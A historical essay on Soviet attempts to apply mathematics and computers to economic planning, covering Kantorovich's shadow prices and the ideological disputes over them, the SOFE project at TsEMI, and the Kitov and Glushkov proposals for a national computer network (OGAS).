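The doctrinal objection had substance, unlike much of the campaign against cybernetics, whose critics had not read the book. In Marx's theory, the value of a product is the labour time that society needs to make it, including the labour already spent on its materials and machines. An untouched coal seam has no value, because nobody made it. Kantorovich's method instead gives a price to anything that limits the plan, and treats labour as one scarce resource among others.

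Suppose a country needs 100 tonnes of coal. A rich mine can supply 60 tonnes at one hour of labour each, and a poor mine supplies the other 40 at three hours each. The total is 180 hours, an average of 1.8 hours a tonne. But one more tonne would have to come from the poor mine, so coal's shadow price is three hours. If the rich mine could produce one more tonne, the country would save two hours. The right to take a tonne from the rich mine therefore has a shadow price of two hours, although nobody's labour created the seam.

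The choice of price affects what people do. If a factory could save a tonne of coal by spending 2.5 hours on insulation, its manager will not do so when coal is priced at the average of 1.8 hours. Yet the saved tonne would free three hours of work at the poor mine, a net saving of half an hour for the country. Kantorovich's method also puts a price on scarce machines, so an investment has to earn enough to justify taking them from other uses. To a Marxist this looked like profit on capital, which Marx had explained as the unpaid labour of workers.

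Kantorovich tried to make his prices acceptable by renaming them. He called them "resolving multipliers" in 1939, "most expedient valuations" by 1954, and later "objectively determined valuations". Anatoly Vershik, a mathematician who had studied under him, admired the last name and explains in *L. V. Kantorovich and linear programming* (2007) that Marxists had no argument against the word "objectively". Critics still noticed that the name avoided the word "prices".

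Kantorovich also reinterpreted Marx, who had written of "socially necessary" labour time but had never given a way to calculate it. Kantorovich argued that how much labour was necessary depended on the best plan. In the coal example, every price can be stated in hours of labour, even the price of access to the rich mine. On this reading, his method measured socially necessary labour time, and only a socialist country could use it nationally, because under capitalism nobody drew up a plan for the whole economy.

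Kantorovich thought that planners had to know the mathematics to put the economic laws of socialism into effect, and Boldyrev quotes an analogy he used in 1960 to explain why. A hanging chain takes up its curve whether or not the person holding its ends knows any mathematics. Kantorovich compared the economic laws of socialism instead to a slide that brings an object down in the shortest time, which has the right curve only if its designer can calculate it.

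The British Marxist Maurice Dobb argued in 1967 that the method didn't conflict with Marx. Shadow prices corresponded to the "market prices" that Marx discussed in the unfinished third volume of *Capital*, whereas the first volume dealt with long-run prices. Ellman, who met Novozhilov in Leningrad in 1966, found that he welcomed Dobb's argument. It reconciles the two theories, but it also leaves planners with little need of political economists, because the labour theory explains where value comes from in the long run while mathematicians calculate what coal should cost next year.

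### The contest of 1956–1965

Until 1956 Kantorovich kept quiet about the method, even among mathematicians. Vershik attended his course in another branch of mathematics in 1954–1955 and heard nothing about the method. After Khrushchev's speech against Stalin in February 1956, Kantorovich began to lecture on it widely. At the end of that year a colleague listed for Vershik everything published on the subject in Russian, which came to five or six items. Vershik remembers that mathematicians were enthusiastic about the lectures, while economists were hostile or at best sceptical.

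In the autumn of 1956 Sobolev and the astrophysicist Viktor Ambartsumian signed a letter to the president of the Academy and the head of the Central Committee's science department. The letter, which Kantorovich probably wrote, asked them to publish his works, hold a conference, organise research in an institute and teach the methods to economists. All of this had happened by the end of 1963, though much of it had to be fought for.

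Kantorovich had the most trouble publishing an article he first wrote in 1943 to reconcile his prices with the labour theory. A Marxist journal rejected it in 1945. In 1957 he sent a new version to *Problems of Economics*, the political economists' leading journal, and then revised it four times. At least twice somebody destroyed the proofs when they were ready for printing. Kantorovich wrote a furious letter to the editor, Lev Gatovsky, and sent copies to the Academy and the Central Committee. The president of the Academy also wrote to Gatovsky, and the journal printed a shortened version a year later.

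The book Kantorovich had drafted in 1942 came out in 1959 as *The Best Use of Economic Resources*, with most of the mathematics in appendices. The statistician Aron Boyarsky attacked it in Gosplan's journal, as did Gatovsky and a co-author in *Kommunist*, the Party's theoretical journal.

Kantorovich was not always tactful himself. He compared his move from mathematics to economics with that of Valentina Gaganova, a cotton-mill forewoman who had become famous in 1958 for leaving a leading work team to help one that lagged behind.

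Kantorovich's most useful ally was Vasily Nemchinov, a statistician and a full member of the Academy. Nemchinov had supplied the figures for one of Stalin's speeches in 1928, and twenty years later he lost his main post for publicly opposing Lysenko. In 1958 the two men set up a laboratory of economic-mathematical methods, with Nemchinov's group in Moscow and Kantorovich's in Leningrad. In April 1960, despite several attempts to stop them, they held a national conference that drew more than six hundred people.

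Kantorovich spoke more than seven times. In his last speech he said that "the computer cannot digest some of our economists' scholarly products". To turn such work into something a machine could calculate, he said, people had to remove the generalities and the "water", and then nothing was left except perhaps one large question mark. His student Valery Makarov could not remember him speaking so openly again.

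The political economists had never done the kind of work a computer could take over. Kantorovich proposed using the computer to test whether their work had any content, which probably insulted them more than an offer to automate it would have.

Andrei Kolmogorov gave the conference a way to accept the method without giving up Marx. He said that all problems of finding a maximum use the same mathematics, so the method might look like the "bourgeois" theory of marginal utility, which explains prices by what one more unit is worth to a buyer. In his view, the resemblance did not affect the purity of the Marxist approach. A month later the Academy created a council on mathematics and computers in economics, headed by Nemchinov.

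Support from abroad was less helpful. In 1961 the American economist Robert Campbell concluded in an article that Kantorovich's and Novozhilov's ideas would force Soviet economists to free themselves from the limits of Marxist theory. The two men's enemies had been saying the same thing. Soviet libraries kept the article in closed collections, and according to Vershik, Kantorovich and Novozhilov had to prove that they disagreed with it. Vershik thinks Campbell described the situation quite accurately.

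The last dispute was over the Lenin Prize, the highest honour in Soviet science. Novozhilov and a group of Leningrad mathematicians nominated Kantorovich in 1960 without success. A joint nomination of Kantorovich, Nemchinov and Novozhilov failed in 1963. Their supporters then tried nominating Nemchinov alone. The economist Albert Vainshtein wrote to Kantorovich that this was to avoid staining Nemchinov's "communist toga" by association with people outside the Party.

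In 1964 the newspaper *Izvestiya* printed an article praising the three men. Boyarsky, by then head of TsSU's research institute, and the political economist Yakov Kronrod wrote a reply, arguing that treating land or equipment as a source of value alongside labour led to a theory that contradicted economic reality. A copy went to the prize committee. Kolmogorov wrote to the committee that multipliers like Kantorovich's turn up in many fields, and that anyone who rejected them would have to call the calculus of variations anti-Marxist. He added that he knew of no other general way to set prices so that a profitable enterprise would also be a useful one.

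The political economists never answered that point with a pricing rule of their own. Konstantin Ostrovityanov, a vice-president of the Academy, and the veteran planner Stanislav Strumilin gathered fourteen economists to sign a letter of protest to *Pravda*. Sobolev and Aleksei Lyapunov wrote a letter opposing it, and *Pravda* printed neither. The committee put off its decision for a year and gave all three men the prize in 1965, though Nemchinov had died the year before.

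### Rebel or loyal servant

Vershik sees these years as a struggle between reason and dogma. He believes that the Soviet system could not absorb new ideas. He attributes the hostility to Kantorovich to psychological causes, since the theory was easy to present in a broadly Marxist spirit. Boldyrev instead describes Kantorovich as a man who was loyal to the regime all his life and used its ideology and bureaucracy very skilfully. On this reading, Kantorovich's claim that only socialism could use his method on a large scale was partly a way to win over policymakers.

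Much of Kantorovich's conduct fits Boldyrev's account. He had others sign letters that he had probably written, and he knew whom to send copies to. He did not join the 99 mathematicians who protested in 1968 on behalf of a dissident colleague, though close friends did. In 1975 he shared the Nobel prize in economics with Tjalling Koopmans. Koopmans told the Swedish audience that the theory applied to any economic system, whereas Kantorovich began with the special problems of the Soviet economy and praised Marx and Lenin. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, by then a dissident, won the peace prize in the same year. Kantorovich quietly declined to sign the petition that Soviet academics organized against Sakharov's award.

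But he was also afraid, and with reason. The American economist Raymond Powell met him in Leningrad in 1957 and found him almost paralysed with nervousness, whispering, his hands trembling. When Powell asked whether Gosplan had shown any interest in Kantorovich's works, he replied that "the people at Gosplan could read them if they wanted to". Aron Katsenelinboigen, who knew him, could not tell when he was defending the labour theory as a tactic and when he believed in it. Vershik himself admits that Kantorovich sometimes went too far in using the official language.

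The two accounts therefore agree on much of what Kantorovich did. Vershik's larger claim, that the system could not accept innovations, is weaker, and his memoir includes some of the evidence against it. The authorities adopted Kantorovich's taxi fares in 1961, and officers at military computing centres studied linear programming before most civilians could read about it. Vershik was right that new methods met resistance even in factories that should have wanted them, but in his example, a method of cutting materials conflicted with a bonus for collecting scrap, which has more to do with incentives than dogma.

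### A contest for Gosplan's work

Safronov, who has read the papers of Gosplan's board, attributes the rise of the mathematical economists to a struggle between Gosplan and the Academy over who would write the plan. Gosplan was weak. By the start of 1954 only four people there were responsible for long-term planning, and Khrushchev repeatedly reorganised the committee. His regional economic councils favoured their own regions and started more construction projects than they could finish. In the spring of 1958, ten of Russia's 67 councils still had not told the republic's planners what they intended to build that year.

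Khrushchev did not want to admit that his reform had failed, and the Academy's economists offered him a way to avoid doing so. They promised to set prices so that enterprises seeking the highest profit would make what the country needed without being ordered to. Kantorovich and Novozhilov had been unable to win support for their ideas for about twenty years. Nemchinov won it by promising scientific planning to officials who wanted central control, more freedom to factory directors, and orders for their machines to computer designers.

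Сафронов thinks the group also got its ideas into the Party Programme of 1961, which made it an unbreakable law to achieve the greatest results at the least cost. He reads this as a linear programming problem in general form. Taken literally, it is not quite one, because a planner can maximise results for a given cost or minimise cost for a given result, but not both at once.

In 1963 Nemchinov published a scheme for planning the whole economy. Enterprises would tell the planners what they could produce, and a huge optimising calculation would distribute state orders among them. Any change in an enterprise's technical conditions would require recalculating the entire plan. His pamphlet opened a series on improving planning, and no one who worked at Gosplan wrote any of its first ten books. Сафронов concludes that the scheme would have transferred planning itself from Gosplan to the Academy.

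The mathematical economists resisted planners who tried to enter this field. In 1964 N. I. Kovalev, who ran Gosplan's computing centre, published a book on computers in planning. Igor Birman of TsEMI, the Academy's new Central Economic Mathematical Institute, prepared a devastating review, which *Izvestiya* published under the names of three academicians. In January 1965 nine economists, most of them from TsEMI, attacked a model of Kovalev's in *Problems of Economics*. One of the nine was a V. Kossov, probably the Vladimir Kossov who joined Gosplan a year later and whose memories of working there are now a main source on how planners worked.

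The Academy briefly seemed to have won. In May 1963 Gosplan's board told its research institute to draft the methodological rules for preparing the 1966–1970 plan, taking account of the debate on planning methods, and to work with economic institutes on questions such as the best proportions for the economy. After Khrushchev's fall in October 1964, the new government restored a single, stronger Gosplan, and the arrangement ended.

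Safronov's explanation fits these years well. It explains why the champions of computing attacked a Gosplan official who was promoting computers, which an account of reason against dogma cannot. But it doesn't explain the refusals of 1943 and 1944, when Kantorovich was one professor with no institute behind him and threatened nobody's budget.

### What SOFE proposed

The government founded TsEMI in 1963 under Nikolai Fedorenko. In the late 1960s its staff developed SOFE, the "system of optimal functioning of the economy", which extended Nemchinov's ideas to drawing up and carrying out every plan in the country. The title of Ericson's *The Growth and Marcescence of SOFE* (2018) applies to SOFE a botanical term, marcescence, for leaves that wither but do not drop off.

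Planners would begin by choosing a single measure of success for the economy. The centre and the lower levels would then work out the plan in repeated exchanges. In a simple version, the centre announces provisional prices for scarce inputs, and each branch of industry replies with its most profitable plan at those prices. The centre raises the price of any input the branches request too much of, and repeats this until requests match supplies. Enterprises would bid for the resulting orders and sign contracts with one another. They would finance themselves with credit instead of grants, and could sell what they made beyond the plan at negotiated prices. A nationwide computer system would collect and process the figures.

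All this looked a lot like a market, but the state would still own everything and choose the plan's goal. The economists disagreed about what that goal should be. Kantorovich wanted to maximise output in proportions that politicians had fixed. Nemchinov wanted to base the goal on scientific norms for what people ought to consume, and Viktor Volkonsky of TsEMI wanted to derive it from buyers' demand. Kantorovich's proposal would have given the last word on the economy to the Politburo, Nemchinov's to experts and Volkonsky's to customers.

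The scheme depended on figures that Soviet planning did not produce. Ericson counts more than 400 million basic norms for the use of materials, which officials changed constantly and often set too optimistically in order to pressure factories. Because several ministries might make the same product, the official balances for many critical goods covered only about 60 percent of what the country produced. Economists also had to simplify their models to make them solvable, and Ericson thinks they obtained precise answers to the wrong problem.

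The back-and-forth between centre and branches also had a weakness, because a branch could do better by understating what it could produce. Western economists were beginning to study such behaviour with game theory, the mathematics of conflict and bargaining. Boldyrev points out that official ideology had some room for optimal planning but none for models of self-interested people in conflict, so Soviet economists made only a few inconclusive attempts to apply game theory to planning. Ideology thus kept the mathematical economists from analysing the feature of Soviet planning most likely to make their methods fail.

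Polterovich, who worked at TsEMI, also blames the theory that he and his colleagues had learned from the West. The theory described market competition but left out rationing, queues and black markets, which Soviet economists started to work on too late. Ellman spent 1965 to 1967 as a British exchange student in the Moscow University department that taught these methods. He found the search for an optimum bizarre in a country where decent food in the shops, without queues, would have been a more useful goal.

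### How Gosplan contained it

Gosplan's main objection was that TsEMI's optimal plans were at best forecasts. They showed only what would be best if all the figures were right, whereas a Soviet plan was an order that somebody was responsible for carrying out. The critics also complained that SOFE's supporters did not understand how planners consciously applied "objective economic laws", though Kantorovich had used the word "consciously" to protect his own work.

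Ericson adds that administrators rejected control through prices because it threatened their own control of the economy. Gosplan used computers to process information, but it considered optimisation results only in preliminary discussions, and they did not change its decisions. Its staff built an 18-sector model for 1976–1990, with tables of 260 products for the end of each five-year period, but never included the results in a plan.

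Small experiments tested SOFE's ideas. One was a calculation of the best sites for cement works in Central Asia. Others judged enterprises by financial measures or slightly changed the pricing rules. The experiments gave the expected results in what Ericson calls "hothouse" conditions, but they also disrupted the rest of the planned economy or changed who got what, and officials closed them down. The 1967 price reform evened out profitability between branches but did not introduce shadow prices.

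Kantorovich had his own doubts about SOFE. According to Romanovsky, he thought people expected too much of TsEMI. After he moved to Moscow in 1971, he worked on transport and on the spread of new technology, and he got on well with the head of Gosplan, Nikolai Baibakov. Even limited use of his methods was declining, and in the early 1980s he complained that the number of industries making and using such calculations had halved between the 1976–1980 plan and the next one.

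In his last interview he wondered whether he had been mistaken about where his models would work. Perhaps, he said, they needed "not the socialist person but the communist person", meaning someone who put society's interests above their own. In the Soviet economy, planners and managers could lose by giving the model true figures.

### University chairs and the national plan

The mathematical economists did much better in the universities. Leningrad started a special year of mathematical training for economists in 1959, and Moscow followed in 1960. By 1964 Moscow had a division of "economic cybernetics", which other universities copied, and in 1965 the new field got its own journal. The Academy and the universities could create posts and courses on their own, while changing how the country set prices required the consent of Gosplan, the ministries and the Party leadership.

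The name of the field also made it easier to accept. Boldyrev, in *Supplemental Appendix for “Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century”*, observes that institutions classified it under "mathematical methods" or "economic cybernetics" and never as economic theory. The political economists kept the label "economic theory", and with it their place in the curriculum. After the Lenin Prize, the two groups had little left to fight about, as long as the mathematicians offered techniques and not a theory of value.

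Many of the people TsEMI hired were also not much interested in planning. From the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s antisemitism closed the leading mathematics departments to many Jewish scholars, and TsEMI took some of them in. Anatole Katok could do pure mathematics there alongside his work on economic problems, "if any", as a biographer puts it. When the young mathematician Yuri Kabanov asked what an investment portfolio was, his head of laboratory told him to forget about it and do something more applied. Most of the field's work remained abstract, and some of it was brilliant.

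Rindzevičiūtė (2019), in *The Unlikely Revolutionaries*, disputes the usual view that Soviet scientists gained their independence by giving up influence over government. She argues that cybernetics and the sciences of decision-making changed what officials understood by good government, even where they failed to change the institutions. Boldyrev also records some real cooperation between TsEMI and Gosplan, despite strained relations. When Gorbachev began his reforms, economists who had taken part in the debates on SOFE, such as Abel Aganbegyan, Nikolai Petrakov and Stanislav Shatalin, became influential advisers. Ericson finds the main economic components of those reforms in SOFE. By the time the mathematical economists gained a say in policy, however, the government was dismantling central planning and was not asking them to calculate the best plan.

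### Whose authority was at stake

Kantorovich threatened the political economists' authority to say what a price meant, though no machine was going to do their work. They replied that only labour creates value, and since this followed from the doctrine they taught, it is hard to separate conviction from self-interest. The surviving evidence is mostly their reviews and letters, written in the language of doctrine, and the recollections of Kantorovich and his pupils. None of it is a private admission by the political economists that they feared for their standing. But the proofs of an article were destroyed twice, which suggests that somebody was worried about more than an error in it. Doctrine alone can't explain what happened afterwards, because the state awarded its highest scientific prize for work on shadow prices in 1965 and went on setting actual prices without them.

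Gosplan's officials had more to lose, because SOFE would have taken the central decisions away from them. They objected on doctrinal grounds in 1954, and later argued that a forecast is not an order. They also pointed to the lack of data and computing power, and on this they were largely right. They were willing to let factories and provinces use the same mathematics, so they did not object to the method itself. The evidence that they were protecting their power is what they accepted and refused, along with Romanovsky's story. No source reports a planner saying he would lose his job because of linear programming.

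## Proposals for a national computer network, from Kitov to OGAS

TsEMI's optimal plans needed accurate figures from every factory, which Soviet planning did not supply. Several engineers thought they could solve this by linking the country's computers into one network that would collect figures where goods were made and send them to planners in Moscow. Anatolii Kitov, the army engineer who had helped to make cybernetics respectable, proposed such a network to Khrushchev in 1959. Viktor Glushkov, the mathematician who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in 1962 and worked on it until his death in 1982. His version became famous as OGAS, the all-state automated system, a name that dates only from the early 1970s.

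Most of the evidence comes from supporters of these projects. *Anatoly Ivanovich Kitov* (Shilov and Kitov, 2021) collects documents, memoirs and historians' essays about the army engineer. One of its editors, Vladimir Kitov, is the engineer's son, and the editors say openly that they want to do Anatoly Kitov justice. Glushkov's story rests largely on what he recorded in January 1982, the month he died. Kuteinikov's (2011) dissertation on OGAS instead draws on the files of the government, Gosplan and the State Committee for Science and Technology, but he could not get the records of top-level discussions.

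### Kitov and the army

The idea of a national computer network grew out of military work. In the mid-1950s the United States was building SAGE, a chain of computerised command posts to coordinate its defence against bombers. The Soviet Union responded with three systems, one against aircraft, one against missiles and one for tracking objects in space, each with its own computer network. Kitov, who ran the Defence Ministry's first computing centre, thought civilians should have something similar. In a popular 1958 booklet he described computing centres all over the country, joined into one information service for every institution.

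He sent the booklet to Khrushchev with a letter dated 7 January 1959. He wrote that the country was losing "huge sums" through poor management, and that campaigns to cut administrative staff kept failing because offices still worked by the old methods. He proposed installing computers first in the largest factories and some government departments, then linking them into bigger groups and eventually into a single automated system for the whole economy. Many administrators would lose their posts, and whole offices would close.

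Kitov expected those people to resist. He therefore asked for a new agency with the power to inspect all ministries, committees and factories, redesign their work and force them to carry out the changes. Kuteinikov and Shilov, in an essay for the collection, argue that such an agency would have pushed aside the Party's bodies. They add that nothing else would have made factories automate, since factories had no economic reason to.

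Khrushchev's staff took the letter seriously. Leonid Brezhnev, then a secretary of the Central Committee, ordered a commission under Admiral Aksel Berg, and in December 1959 the government called for new computers for economic analysis, planning and statistics. But it did not call for the national network or automated management, which were the letter's main proposals.

By then Kitov had already written a second proposal, some 200 pages long and top secret, which became known as the "Red Book". He argued that the army needed its full computing power only in wartime, so a single network could serve both the army and the economy. In peacetime the military centres would solve economic and scientific problems, and hidden lines would connect them to civilian stations that collected data. The country would not have to buy the machines twice or scatter them among small enterprises. Georgii Mironov,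 who worked under Kitov, recalled that military staff were to run the centres because they were more disciplined.

Kitov had also criticised the Defence Ministry for being slow to adopt computers, and the Central Committee sent his proposal to that same ministry for an opinion. A ministry commission rejected it, arguing that one network could not efficiently handle both military and civilian work. This objection is stronger than Kitov's admirers allow, because in a crisis the army would have taken the computers away from the economy just when planners most needed them, and any civilian station could have leaked secrets. Gerovitch, who also has an essay in the collection, suspects that the officers feared being blamed for trouble in the civilian economy.

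Kitov's superiors at the ministry then accused him of ignoring the leading role of the Party, slandering the command of the armed forces, careerism and lapses in his work. As punishment, he lost his Party membership and his post at the computing centre in June 1960. Mironov says he also had to leave the Defence Ministry. But the collection's archival appendix lists an official assessment of him from November 1962 and an extract from an order of the defence minister from 1967, so he probably kept his rank for some years.

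In a 1996 interview, Kitov attributed the refusal to job protection, saying that people in power disliked the prospect of computers leaving many of them with nothing to do. But military officers judged the Red Book, and no general stood to lose his command if the army's computers were also used for economic planning. The planners and accountants whose work was at risk had no say in the decision. A simpler explanation is that Kitov had complained about his superiors to higher authorities, and that the army did not want to share its computers.

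Planners do seem to have forced out another pioneer, Isaak Brook, who headed a computer laboratory at the Academy of Sciences and had proposed a hierarchy of machines for economic data in 1956. The government later put his institute under Gosplan, whose officials reportedly regarded his ideas as a "revolt" and made him retire. He had said publicly that the Party's system of management reacted fast but had no feedback. Gerovitch takes the story from the Russian original of Boris Malinovsky's history of Soviet computing. The English version, *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010), is partly a memoir, and Malinovsky had worked at Glushkov's institute. Even in this account, the officials objected to Brook's insubordination, and nobody mentions a threat to their jobs.

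### What Kitov expected of the machines

Kitov kept publishing even though the Party had just expelled him. In 1960 he, Berg and Lyapunov promised in the Party journal *Kommunist* that computers would cut the time needed to plan supplies from three or four months to three days and halve the administrative staff. Since the Party's own journal still printed him, doctrine is very unlikely to have caused his fall.

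He was more careful about the mathematics than about the savings. In a 1961 article, he conceded that no computer of the time could handle a single detailed balance for the whole economy, which would need millions of indicators and billions of pieces of data. He proposed layers of models instead, in which a model of one industry or region would work mostly in physical quantities and pass only totals up to the next layer.

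Kitov also argued that Moscow should not try to control anything where the damage would be done before reports could reach the centre and orders could come back. If a local unit lacked the information to keep itself stable, a higher body had to step in. A ministry that learns of a broken furnace from the monthly returns is too late to help with the repair, but it may be the only body that knows where the country needs the next furnace. He also wanted planners to add a margin to each target, like the tolerances engineers set for machine parts, so that one changed figure would not upset the whole plan.

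These were good ideas, and they weaken the case for a network that runs everything, because if most decisions belong at the lower level, a factory needs a computer more than a connection to Moscow.

### Alarm in Washington

American officials worried that the Soviet Union might succeed. The CIA set up a section to study Soviet cybernetics, and it reported on plans for a "unified information network". On 20 October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, wrote a secret memorandum to the president's brother Robert. He expected the commitment to cybernetics to give the Soviet Union a tremendous advantage, and thought that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be running whole groups of Soviet industries. If America went on ignoring cybernetics, he wrote, "we are finished". In 1963 an American reviewer of the volume that contained Kitov's article suggested that cybernetics might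 be one of the weapons with which Khrushchev meant to "bury" the West.

The Americans were reacting to announcements, as the network in October 1962 consisted only of proposals and newspaper articles. Four months later, young researchers from Kiev and Moscow wrote to Khrushchev that the Soviet Union was falling further behind in computing. Glushkov and the economist Vasily Nemchinov had arranged the letter. Khrushchev put it before the Party's ruling Presidium, which rebuked several ministers, and in May 1963 the government ordered faster introduction of computers in the economy. Experts in both countries had found that they could get attention by pointing to the other side's progress.

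### Glushkov's forecast and his design

Glushkov made his best-known forecast in *Pravda* on 14 October 1962, writing that without a radical reorganisation, planning would occupy the entire adult population of the Soviet Union by 1980. If about three million officials tracked the economy in 1960, the figure usually given, and the country had some 180 million adults in 1980, the number of officials would have had to grow about sixtyfold, or by 23 percent a year.

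Forecasts of this kind assume that the work of planning grows much faster than the economy, because any new product may affect every existing one. If the number of products doubles, the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples. But most products have no direct link with one another, and planners who could not keep up grouped products together, so no huge workforce of clerks appeared. The forecast is best read as advocacy, because the man who made it was about to ask for a great deal of money.

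In November 1962 Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, introduced Glushkov to Aleksei Kosygin, then a deputy head of the government, who backed him. From September 1963 Glushkov chaired an interagency council that was to bring computers into the economy, and by the end of 1964 his team had finished a preliminary design. A working group under N. E. Kobrinsky also had its own version of a network in the early 1960s.

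The proposed network had three levels. About 6,000 local centres would collect figures from enterprises, 50 larger ones in the main industrial cities would process them, and one centre in Moscow would run the network and serve the government. At that time the planning, supply, statistical and financial agencies each gathered much the same information from a factory. Under the design a factory would enter each figure once, and anyone with the right authority could then retrieve it from anywhere on the network. No economic information was to circulate outside the system. A new state committee would control all of it.

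The team thought that this would give planners accurate data "as if first-hand" and prevent any distortion on the way up. They were right about distortion on the way up, but the factory still supplied the data, and a manager who padded his coal norm could type the padded figure into a terminal. Although wasteful, the four separate channels at least gave a suspicious official four reports to compare.

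Glushkov also wanted to replace banknotes with electronic payments, which he hoped would restrict theft, bribery and speculation. Keldysh advised him that this would only stir up "unnecessary emotions", so he moved the proposal from the main design to a separate note to the Central Committee, which never approved it. Gerovitch uses the episode to test the influence of ideology. Communism was supposed to do without money, so leaders who cared about doctrine should have liked the idea. The test is weaker than it looks, because Glushkov would have kept the rouble and recorded where each one went. People who took bribes had the most to fear from such records, and could have objected for reasons unrelated to Marxism.

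Besides introducing computers, he wanted to design every official's working day and week in detail, with lists of duties and documents and fixed times for dealing with each. Even an official whose job was safe might well have dreaded this.

### What the network would cost

Several sets of figures for the network are in circulation, and writers often mix them.

| Version | Centres | Cost and return | Source |
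|---|---|---|---|
| Design of 1964 | 1 in Moscow, 50 regional, 6,000 local | about 5 billion roubles; a million staff released | the design itself |
| The same project as Glushkov remembered it | about 100 large, 20,000 others | 20 billion roubles over fifteen years, returning at least 100 billion | his recollections |
| Project of 1975 | 200 shared, 2,500 serving groups of enterprises, 22,500 in single enterprises | 40 billion roubles | archival files and later histories |

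Popular accounts usually describe one centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local terminals, which looks like a blend of these versions.

Glushkov is the only source for the promised return of 100 billion roubles. He also recalled that the first five billion spent would pay for themselves within five years. Nobody has produced the calculation, but the figures of 1964 allow a rough check. The design would have released a million people from accounting, planning and management, and needed 300,000 specialists to run it. The average wage was then about 90 roubles a month, so a net saving of 700,000 salaries comes to roughly three quarters of a billion roubles a year. At that rate, the five billion would have been recovered in six or seven years, if the network had worked and the agencies had let the people go. To return 100 billion in fifteen years, the network would have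 had to make the whole economy more productive, which depended on the quality of its data.

### TsSU against Gosplan

The government considered the design in July 1965 and sent it to TsSU, the statistical agency, for reworking. Glushkov remembered the meeting as being in November 1964, so his recollections may be unreliable on details.

Glushkov blamed Vladimir Starovsky, the head of TsSU, who had also helped to turn down Kantorovich. By Glushkov's account, Starovsky argued that Lenin had founded TsSU and that it was coping with the tasks he had given it, and persuaded Kosygin, by now prime minister, that the government already had all the information it needed. No known record confirms this conversation. It is plausible, though, because TsSU would have had to hand its main business to Glushkov's new committee, and by 1966 it had drawn up a competing network based on its existing accounting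 stations.

Reform economists disliked the project for different reasons. They wanted to give enterprises more freedom and let profit guide them, and they thought the network would preserve an outdated centralised system and use up the money for reform. They doubted that anyone could model a whole economy reliably. They also said that computers would produce the same distorted results faster as long as agencies and factories could manipulate the figures. Glushkov complained that these economists had won Kosygin over by telling him that their reform would cost no more than the paper it was printed on. His complaint may be unfair, but he lost the argument over priorities. In the autumn of 1965 Kosygin launched his reform of enterprises and spent far less than five billion roubles on a network.

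Glushkov's team had placed the network's centres to suit the regional economic councils. The reform replaced the councils with ministries, so the network lost its intended users. Gerovitch gives this as the main reason for the proposal's defeat in 1965. The dates do not quite fit, because the government sent the design back in July and the Party decided on the ministries only in September, but officials may well have known by July that the change was coming.

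In March 1966 the Party and government settled on a compromise. TsSU would develop the national network, while each ministry built its own computing centre and put management systems into its factories. TsSU wanted to organise the network by region, and Gosplan wanted to organise it by groups of industries. Gosplan objected that TsSU's network would only collect statistics, and that autumn its chairman, Nikolai Baibakov, had an expert commission examine TsSU's design. TsSU replied that Gosplan's alternative was a collection of mismatched ministry systems. Both criticisms were fair. Officials stopped calling the project "unified", and by 1970 the country had more than 400 separate, unconnected management systems.

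The politicians had a practical reason to prefer Gosplan's approach. The Politburo regularly gave Gosplan problems to solve and expected several worked-out solutions to choose from. TsSU's design had no tools for this, and Glushkov's depended on optimisation methods that mathematicians had not yet made to work for a whole economy.

### The Politburo, October 1970

Three developments revived the project at the end of the 1960s. The leadership was losing interest in the 1965 reform and returning to central control. Soviet industry was about to produce a new series of computers modelled on the American IBM 360. News of ARPANET also arrived. The American Defense Department was building this network to connect computers at universities and other institutions. Glushkov made a new proposal meant to please everyone. The ministries would keep their own systems, and a national network would connect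 them.

Historians usually date the Politburo's discussion of the OGAS proposal to 1 October 1970. Kuteinikov, comparing Glushkov's memories with the official papers, could date the meeting only to between 28 September and 8 October. Glushkov remembered that Brezhnev was in Baku and Kosygin was in Cairo for the funeral of the Egyptian president, Nasser, on 1 October, so the usual date is probably right.

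Nearly everything else that people repeat about the meeting comes from Glushkov. *Memoires of Victor Glushkov* tells his story using material that a Kiev journalist passed to Malinovsky, who also had tapes from Glushkov's widow. In this account, Mikhail Suslov, the Party's chief ideologist, chaired the meeting, and most speakers supported the plan. Then the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, described a visit to a poultry farm near Minsk, where a simple computer switched the lights and played music when a hen laid an egg. He proposed automating all the poultry farms first and thinking about a national system afterwards. Suslov closed by admitting that they might be making a mistake, but said the change was too revolutionary to carry out at once.

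Glushkov later heard, second hand, that before the meeting Garbuzov had warned Kosygin that the Central Committee would use the new committee to check on how the government ran the economy. Gerovitch treats Kosygin's fear as a rumour. If the story is true, the finance minister defeated the plan with an argument about power between the Party and the government, not clerks' jobs. The cost also gave him an obvious reason to oppose the programme, though five billion roubles over five years would have been less than one percent of the state budget.

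The outcome is better documented, because the decree survives. It is dated 8 October 1970, although some accounts put the decision in 1971. The government restored a modest computing department inside the State Committee for Science and Technology instead of creating a powerful state committee for improving management. It approved a network of computing centres and management systems for individual enterprises, but dropped the idea of a single system to run the economy.

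Glushkov remembered this decree as a defeat, but Kuteinikov treats it as a revival, because it took the project away from TsSU and Gosplan and gave it back to the scientists, along with a new research institute. They spent another ten years on the design and let each ministry keep its own centres, so the network became a service for the existing agencies. Kuteinikov attributes the eightfold rise in cost, from 5 to 40 billion roubles, to that compromise. This seems only partly right. The ministries' demands could explain why the later project had about four times as many centres, but each centre also cost nearly twice as much.

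The State Committee had built 21 of the 200 planned shared centres by 1985, and they served about 2,000 enterprises. In December 1978 engineers exchanged data between computers in Moscow, Riga, Kiev, Tashkent and Tomsk, but this remained an experiment. The data lines kept failing, so users carried stacks of punched cards to the centres and took printouts home. Kitov wrote to Gorbachev in 1985 in a last attempt to revive the network. Two years later the government began to free enterprises from detailed orders, and by then personal computers had made the design obsolete.

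### Three explanations

*InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) studies how the future users of the technology changed it. The cyberneticists wanted to use computers to reform the government, but officials used them to preserve existing practices. Each ministry could build a system that tightened control over its own factories without sharing information with rival ministries. Between 1971 and 1975 the number of such systems grew almost sevenfold, often on incompatible machines. Fear of computers as such does not easily explain this pattern, since officials welcomed the ones that served their interests.

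Gerovitch also makes a good criticism of the designers. They believed that no part of the system would work properly without the rest, so they would not start small and let it grow. When the government rejected the full system, there was nothing useful to keep.

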